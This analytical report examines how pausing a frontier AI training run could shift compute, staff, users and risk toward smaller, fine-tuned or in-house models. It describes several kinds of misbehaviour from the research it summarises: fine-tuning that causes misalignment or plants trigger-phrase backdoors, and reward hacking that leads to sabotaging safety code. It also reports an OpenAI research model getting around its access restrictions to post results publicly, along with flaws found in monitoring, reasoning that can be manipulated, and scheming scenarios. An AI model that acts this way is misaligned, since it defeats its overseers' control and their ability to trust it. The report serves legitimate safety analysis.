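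The paper also suggests that the pattern may have arisen because labs were building ever larger runs, which led researchers to methods that suit large runs. If computing stopped growing for a long time, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Finding them would weaken the case that a limit on scaling also limits progress. It would also make small models more capable, which matters most for displacement.

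Evidence about tiny experiments may not apply to a lab that has halted a single run. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, excluding final training runs. That would cover twelve runs at the mid-range estimate of GPT-4.5's training cost. Researchers with that budget can test ideas at close to full scale. The objection from Gundlach and colleagues is stronger against a long limit on all large experiments than against a short pause in one of them.

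In August 2026, while OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI links the long-term rise to wider use of its coding agents and says its computing capacity has also grown. The available evidence does not show whether the pause increased the number of experiments, or how much any of them improved the company's models.

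### People are harder to move

Some skills transfer easily. Engineers who keep a large run going know how to find faults across thousands of chips, which is just as useful for serving customers or training another model. People who build practice tasks and automatic graders for RL can build tests for dangerous abilities, which also need tasks and graders. Moving the same people into other work, such as studying a model's internal mechanisms, would probably take more retraining.

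Staff are less of a bottleneck now that a lab can use some of its chips to run AI agents that do research work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth were using more than $7,000. A lab with spare chips could therefore start more projects without hiring anyone.

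The lab would still need people to supervise its agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents produced. When a flagship run stops, its senior researchers may therefore be a scarcer resource than its chips, and where they go next could matter more.

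Reassigning staff does not guarantee that a company keeps their skills, because employees, unlike rented chips, can leave. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. A safety team that loses its leaders can't make good use of extra computing.

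### The promise of 20 percent for safety

In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had available at the time. It never kept the promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20 percent. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

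According to Quartz, one person said that OpenAI had never settled whether its promise to the team meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent in each.

The promised share would also have shrunk as OpenAI's computing grew. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 21,000 H100s, which was roughly 5 percent of its fleet a year later and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have fully kept a promise based on its 2023 computing while devoting almost none of its later growth to safety. The effect of any rule that fixes a share of computing for safety work therefore depends on how the rule defines that computing.

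The case shows that safety researchers can want more computing than they get. It is from 2024 and concerns a standing budget, so it isn't direct evidence of what OpenAI would do with chips freed by a pause. A company that says it will use a pause for safety work could fail to do so even if it has useful projects, because every other team could also use the chips.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video-generation app, about six months after launch. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described the closure as part of a wider retreat from consumer products. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users.

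Tangermann's *Slopped Out* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shut down Sora mainly to free computing for coding and business products based on a forthcoming model code-named Spud. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said the company needed to concentrate its computing on "automated researchers and companies," in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Sora was also reportedly losing about $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen to less than half their peak of around a million, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

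OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing to Spud, its new model, before announcing Sora's closure. Spud was already finished, according to a report by The Information cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model*, so the chips went to running it rather than training it. The computing appears to have gone where OpenAI said it was needed, but the evidence comes from executives and press reports. OpenAI has not published an account of how it used the capacity.

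Sora's computing moved toward the flagship, while the displacement claim is about computing moving away from it. The case still shows how much a lab values a small amount of capacity. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $137 million a day. If Sora's losses were close to its computing bill, the company gave up a well-known product, and with it a planned deal with Disney, to recover less than 1 percent of its computing.

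OpenAI planned to move the Sora team to longer-term projects such as robotics, while Sora's computing power went to coding and business products. Anyone tracing the effects of a halted training run would likewise have to track staff and computers separately.

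## How smaller and fine-tuned models take over users and capabilities

Slowing a flagship model can raise the risk from a smaller one by leading developers to make it more capable or more people to use it. Developers can improve a smaller model without another huge pretraining run, and some methods need very little compute.

### Ways to improve an existing model

More reinforcement learning (RL) can improve a model long after its pretraining ends. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its reasoning model R1 but kept the base model it had released the previous December. R1's score on the 2025 AIME, a math contest, rose from 70 to 87.5 percent. In its release notes, DeepSeek credited the gain to extra post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL. The new version also wrote almost twice as much reasoning per question, so some of the gain came from longer reasoning.

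The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows more recent gains. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 (Epoch AI, 2026). Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came 12 weeks after Kimi K2.5 and scored 3.4 points higher. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came eight weeks after GLM-5 and scored 3.3 points higher. Such quick gains suggest that the developers trained the same base model further, though version numbers aren't proof of this.

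Distillation can take very little data and compute. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 27 to 50 percent. DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale, training a model with 8 billion parameters on the updated R1's reasoning. That model matched one about 30 times its size on the same contest.

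A model can also do better if it reasons for longer before answering. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, its score on a 30-question contest rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two correct answers. OpenAI's "Pro" versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which use more computing on each answer, scored only 0.5 to 1.6 ECI points above the standard versions, which already reason at length.

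Finally, engineers can improve the tools and instructions around a model without changing the model. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested AI agents on more than 80 tasks with and without short written guides to the work. Human-written guides raised the average success rate by 16 percentage points, enough for some smaller models to match larger ones that had no guide. But they worsened results on some tasks, and guides the models wrote for themselves didn't help on average.

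A company that halts a flagship RL run could use the chips for RL on a smaller model. Improving tools takes the fewest chips, so it can continue during almost any kind of slowdown. Better tools would usually help the flagship too, so they can make a smaller model more dangerous without closing the gap between the two.

### How long a flagship keeps its lead

Smaller models have typically taken two to seven months to match an earlier flagship from the same company. Each row of this table pairs two models with similar ECI scores.

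| Smaller model | Score | Earlier flagship | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147.2 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.7 | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.1 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 3 months |

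The uncertainty range on each score is roughly 10 points wide, so differences of one or two points mean little. The index measures general ability, so two models with the same score may still differ in a specific skill such as hacking. The lag may have shortened since these releases. Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching it.

Estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models depend on the tests used. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing so. The estimate from public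 tests is probably too low, because developers can train on the questions or on very similar ones. The estimate from private tests may be too high, because the outside companies that run open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

If a slowdown lasts longer than the smaller models' lag behind the flagship, they could become as capable as the flagship was when the slowdown began. This assumes they keep improving at their usual pace, which is doubtful if their training depends on new flagships.

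### When GPT-5 overtook a larger model

A lab's most capable model need not be the one with the largest training run. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, probably its largest model to date. GPT-5 surpassed it in capability that August, very likely with less training compute.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the reduction to RL for reasoning, which had become a much cheaper way to improve a model than pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

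OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take more time and computing power, and the company needed practice tasks it did not yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes a hardware limit. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, its pretraining run would have taken 10²⁷ operations. Based on estimates from Josh You of Epoch AI, a run of that size would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, leaving too few for customers and experiments.

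A promise to slow the company's largest training run would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the model that replaced it. Computing and ability are even less closely related across companies. This table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are especially uncertain for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Training computing (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
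| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, with less than a seventh of the computing. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 as much computing as Grok 4 used. Kimi K2.5 falls below 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. GPT-4, a far weaker model, is above that level.

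Epoch AI expected the reversal at OpenAI to be temporary. Tripling post-training adds little to the training budget when it makes up 1 percent of the total, but once its share approaches half, expanding it further adds about as much as expanding pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this point was little more than a year away. If the forecast holds, the largest model will usually be the most capable one again, and a commitment tied to size will miss fewer of the most capable models.

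It can be hard to say how much computing a small model used. A company could train a large model, use it to write training data for a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's computing should count toward the small one's total. If it doesn't, the small model can appear to have used little computing even though it depends on the company's largest training run.

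### How fine-tuning can change a model's behavior

Fine-tuning can invalidate the results of a model's earlier safety tests, sometimes by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. On a set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

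In control experiments, the effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code in that second control was identical, so the model seems to have learned something about the intent behind the examples and applied it elsewhere. In another version, the fine-tuned model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

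Fine-tuning can also make small models misaligned, although GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, although a model that small can do little harm.

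The damage can be easy to repair if someone notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behavior with a few hundred harmless training examples. They also identified patterns of internal activity linked to the misbehavior. A company could use these patterns as an early warning during training, but only if it monitors the derived model as well as the original.

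These experiments used deliberately bad training data. A company improving a smaller model would more likely use RL on ordinary coding tasks. The closest evidence for that case comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's RL work that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to weaken the code in 12 percent of cases.

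After ordinary safety training, this model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior. The researchers had given the model knowledge of the cheats and selected tasks where they worked, so the 12 percent is not an estimate for a typical run. The experiment does show that the method a company would use to strengthen a smaller model can also change how it behaves, and that a chat test could miss the change.

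Someone who deliberately misuses a model can fine-tune it, and the fine-tuned model may be able to do more than the released version. OpenAI studied this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology, and practice challenges in a coding environment for hacking.

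The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

The reassurance applied to one model at one time. On Epoch AI's index, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 6.5 points below o3, but by January 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored about a point above o3, before anyone had tried to make it more dangerous. A company could also use the same method to estimate the hazard of its own smaller models during a slowdown, since tests of a model as released can understate what it could do after more training.

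### Three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market but left its other models on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

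Customers could still use every other Anthropic model, including Opus 4.8, the next model down, but some of their software had to change first. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for internal tools that called the suspended models automatically, check whether a replacement needed its own validation or regulatory review, and record which replacement they used.

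The most detailed data on where the work went comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, collected its daily traffic figures. The last column here is the total multiplied by Anthropic's share.

| Week | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
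|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| June 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

The figures don't fully support the post's conclusion that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the share that Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the week of the order to the last week of June, but MiniMax's fell by 4.3 points over the same period even though nobody had suspended its models. Anthropic's remaining models also handled about a fifth more traffic in late June than all its models had before Fable 5 was released.

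Another likely cause of GLM's growth was the release of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai began rolling out on June 13, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. A cheap and capable new model would have gained users even without the order. The post also puts GLM's share at zero in early June, but its own figures show GLM at about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2 percent of the total. GLM's share therefore rose by about 5 percentage points, not the 6.7 that the post reports.

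Data on business spending shows little sign of customers leaving. Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards, tracks how many American businesses pay each AI developer. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4 percent, while the share paying OpenAI was almost flat at 39.5 percent. Only 5.8 percent of businesses that spent money on AI used the platforms that offer open and Chinese models, and 93 percent of those businesses also paid Anthropic. But this measure counts only whether a business pays a developer, so a customer that moved half its work elsewhere and kept one subscription would still count.

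Spending and revenue figures show more disruption. AI spending by customers of Slash, another business card provider, fell about 40 percent from May to June, then doubled in July. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of this spending at 48 percent in June and 68 percent in July. A few large customers can change these figures substantially. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth weakened in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered.

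Reports of a rush to Chinese models are weaker evidence. The Stack quotes an engineer at the data company Databricks who saw "astonishing" demand for GLM-5.2, but the engineer gave no numbers and could not separate the order's effect from that of the model's launch. Chen and Soni of Reuters interviewed an analyst who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement" of American models. They also spoke to a former Hugging Face manager who said large companies usually need several months to change AI systems. The Pentagon's experience fits that estimate. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-June, about three months after excluding Anthropic's products in a separate dispute, the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models.

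Most businesses made little use of Fable 5 after it came back. In the following month it made up 6 percent of the tokens that companies in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 percent of their spending. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of Anthropic spending in July, according to Ramp figures quoted by Willison (2026). Ramp attributes the low use of Fable to its high price. If all of Fable's 6 percent had moved to Anthropic's other models, their traffic would have grown by only about 6.4 percent. When a flagship is this expensive, moving its use to smaller models can therefore add only modestly to their traffic, because customers already do most of their work on them.

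Opus 4.8 also received more work under the terms of Fable 5's return. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so some ordinary work now goes to the weaker model too.

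This substitution may have made little difference to the particular danger in the Amazon report. The researchers had obtained working code to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, which applies only to the reported technique. Mythos 5 is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, and the order did take that extra ability off the market for a time.

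A planned slowdown could lead either more or fewer customers to switch models than the June order did. The order withdrew a model overnight, whereas a company that delays a release keeps selling its existing flagship, so customers have less reason to move. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for most companies to build it into their work, and it was gone for less than three weeks. A six-month delay would give large customers time to switch. The June figures also don't show what Anthropic did with the chips that had been running Fable 5.

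### When users and progress move to rivals

Customers who leave a slowed flagship can also go to another company. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. In its revised policy, quoted by Axios, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe."

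One reply is that a leader's pause also slows the companies that learn from its models, because a rival can't copy a model that doesn't exist or that its developer keeps in-house. There is evidence that some companies learn this way. In the same month that it changed its policy, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

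Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader that pauses for a year but keeps selling its current model. The follower can keep copying that model, so it catches up after four months. If it then continued at full speed, it would end the year eight months ahead. If half its progress had come from copying, it would slow to half speed once it caught up and end the year four months ahead. At that slower pace, a follower that started nine months behind, which is closer to the estimate from private tests, would end the year only a month and a half ahead.

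Nobody has published a reliable measure of how much of a follower's progress comes from copying, so the figure of one-half is only an assumption. The reply is also weaker for OpenAI and Google, which train their own frontier models and would lose little if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for these closest competitors than for the companies that distill from its models.

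## What happens when a withheld model is used in-house

When a company delays only the release of a model, its staff can still use the model to write code, run experiments, produce training data for smaller models and help build its successor. If the company instead stops training early, its staff never get the finished model either.

Delaying a model's release and delaying its use inside the company reduce different risks. Holding back a release keeps customers from misusing the model, for example to break into computer networks. It does much less to prevent an accident inside the company, where the model is already in use. It also lengthens the period in which only the company, and any evaluators it invites, can look for problems.

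Staff would normally use a new model even if it went on sale on time, so only the extra in-house use counts as displacement. Suppose a company planned to give customers 80 percent of a model's computing capacity and staff 20 percent. It then withholds the model and gives staff a quarter of the customers' share, which doubles in-house use. If an hour of in-house use carries three times the remaining risk of an hour of customer use, the displacement ratio D is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. If staff get none of the customers' share, D is 0, no matter how much they already use the model.

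### Fewer users, wider permissions

An hour of in-house use could be more or less dangerous than an hour of public use. In a primer on internal deployment from the safety group Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. A model that improves a company's software has to read and change that code. One that helps with training may control the systems that produce later models, so an error there could affect all of them. Staff may also need a version that refuses less, because filters that block hacking requests would interfere with the company's own security tests.

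But a company has far fewer employees than customers, and it knows who they are. It can record their sessions and cut off their access without breaking a contract. Few employees have a reason to attempt a cyberattack. In-house use therefore probably carries less risk of deliberate misuse per hour, and more risk that a model damages the company's systems or escapes the company's control. A release delay could have a D near 0 for misuse and above 1 for loss of control.

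Stix and colleagues are most concerned about an accident involving a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly used such a model for AI research, or in place of its safety researchers, the model would gain influence over its successors and over the tests meant to catch it. They also worry that very fast, undisclosed progress could let a company gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

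Stix and colleagues expected companies to have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable staff, helps the leading company pull further ahead. They thought it likely that companies would use a growing number of their advanced models only internally, possibly without ever releasing them.

### Models that companies held back

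OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's research on GPT-2 continued throughout. In September 2019 it published a method for fine-tuning the model on human preferences, which companies later used to train chatbots. The experiments used a 774-million-parameter version that had been public for a month, so they very likely began while OpenAI was still withholding it. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text while the researchers were asleep. GPT-2 was too weak for this to do harm, but having few users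 evidently did not guarantee close supervision. The case is well documented because OpenAI published the release schedule and the experiment, though it never gave a full account of how its staff used the model.

The evidence is much weaker for Claude 3.5 Opus, a large Anthropic model that never went on sale. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well. Running it for customers would have been expensive. According to the article, Anthropic instead used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became much better while costing about the same to run.

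A large model can help train a smaller one in two ways. It can write tasks and several possible solutions to each. Software then discards the solutions that fail a test, and the rest become training data. Where no program can check an answer, the large model can judge it, and its scores guide the smaller model's training. According to Patel and colleagues, a better judge produces better training data, so a company can benefit from a strong model that it never sells.

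Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to reject this account in January 2025, when he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had not involved any larger or more expensive model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the Opus story. But Amodei dated the training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original version from June 2024. The SemiAnalysis claim concerns the improved version that Anthropic released under the same name that October, so the denial may not cover it. Still, Patel and colleagues named no source, and Amodei was in a position to know. The case shows how a withheld model could improve a smaller one, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

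Anthropic's next well-known withheld model was Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company limited access to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, and those organizations used it to secure their software. Anthropic's staff also used the model, and the company reported a fourfold gain in their productivity, a figure it called "consistent with our own internal experience of the model."

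Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that figure could mean. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be just as happy without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings, reading and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, considered a gain that large very unlikely. Productivity in one part of a job can rise much faster than in the whole. If coding makes up half of a researcher's work and AI increases the amount of code eightfold, a common economic formula gives an overall gain of the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

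Tests provide some evidence that Mythos Preview was useful for research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its jump in capability, cites Anthropic's report that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. How much it contributed to Anthropic's later models is not public. About two months after the April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with added filters against misuse.

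The prediction that companies would keep their best models to themselves has therefore been only partly right. Companies do use their strongest models internally first, but so far they have put most of them on sale within months. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Companies with large computing bills need the revenue, so they have a strong reason to sell a finished model soon.

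### OpenAI's long-running research model

The most detailed public account of in-house use going wrong concerns a model that OpenAI trained to work on its own for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July, it described what had gone wrong while a limited group of employees was using the model.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The withheld model often kept trying, and sometimes got past security controls. In one test, its user told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the public instructions for the task called for posting them on a public website. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results on the public website.

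OpenAI quickly took the post down, but outsiders had already seen it. The model had found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, and six later record-setting entries on the same public benchmark credited the idea. During testing by an outside company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also found the post and built on it. OpenAI had not released the model, but its research still helped outsiders and a competitor's model.

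OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. The company says tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a model does over hours or days. Its controls also judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never have approved.

OpenAI suspended staff access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has checked what the model is doing. OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored access for a limited group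 of staff. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved or how many unwanted actions the monitor caught. A rerun session may also unfold differently from the original, so the comparison is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a related report on a three-week exercise. In that exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the monitoring OpenAI used for its internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Another OpenAI research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face breach, also in July.

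These events support the primer's general warning better than its main scenario. Internal models got around controls before the public knew they could. But the long-running model told its users in at least one case that it was evading a safeguard, and it was trying to complete the task they had set. A scheming model would hide its methods and aims, and would presumably be harder to catch.

The same events also show how in-house use can make models safer. If OpenAI had released the model after its usual tests, customers might have been the first to discover the problem. A release delay gives a company time to learn from a small group of users, and the resulting tests and monitors can protect its other models too. The company only gets this benefit if it watches those users closely enough to notice failures.

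Supervising models may become harder. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about the widely used method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and some can complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how much confidence developers have in their monitoring.

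### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best public estimate of what in-house models contribute to research comes from METR. In 2026 a METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks where it is clear what counts as success.

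Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives the main estimates, shown here as multiples of the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
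| Benchmark scores, all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The estimate of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raises the benchmark estimate from about 1.7, Anthropic's earlier published figure, to 1.9. With public models alone, the data could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, so people outside the company could have missed the continued acceleration.

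They also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe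 from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### Why researchers must have sped up even more

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

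If the computing power used for training grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from better methods. Suppose computing and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as computing, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

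Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the pace of discovery P depends on effective labor L and experimental computing E:

P = √(L × E)

With E fixed, tripling P requires nine times as much effective labor. Because the size of the speedup is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten, meaning each researcher would do ten days of work per calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which is close to this estimate, but Redwood Research doubted the same kind of self-report about Mythos Preview.

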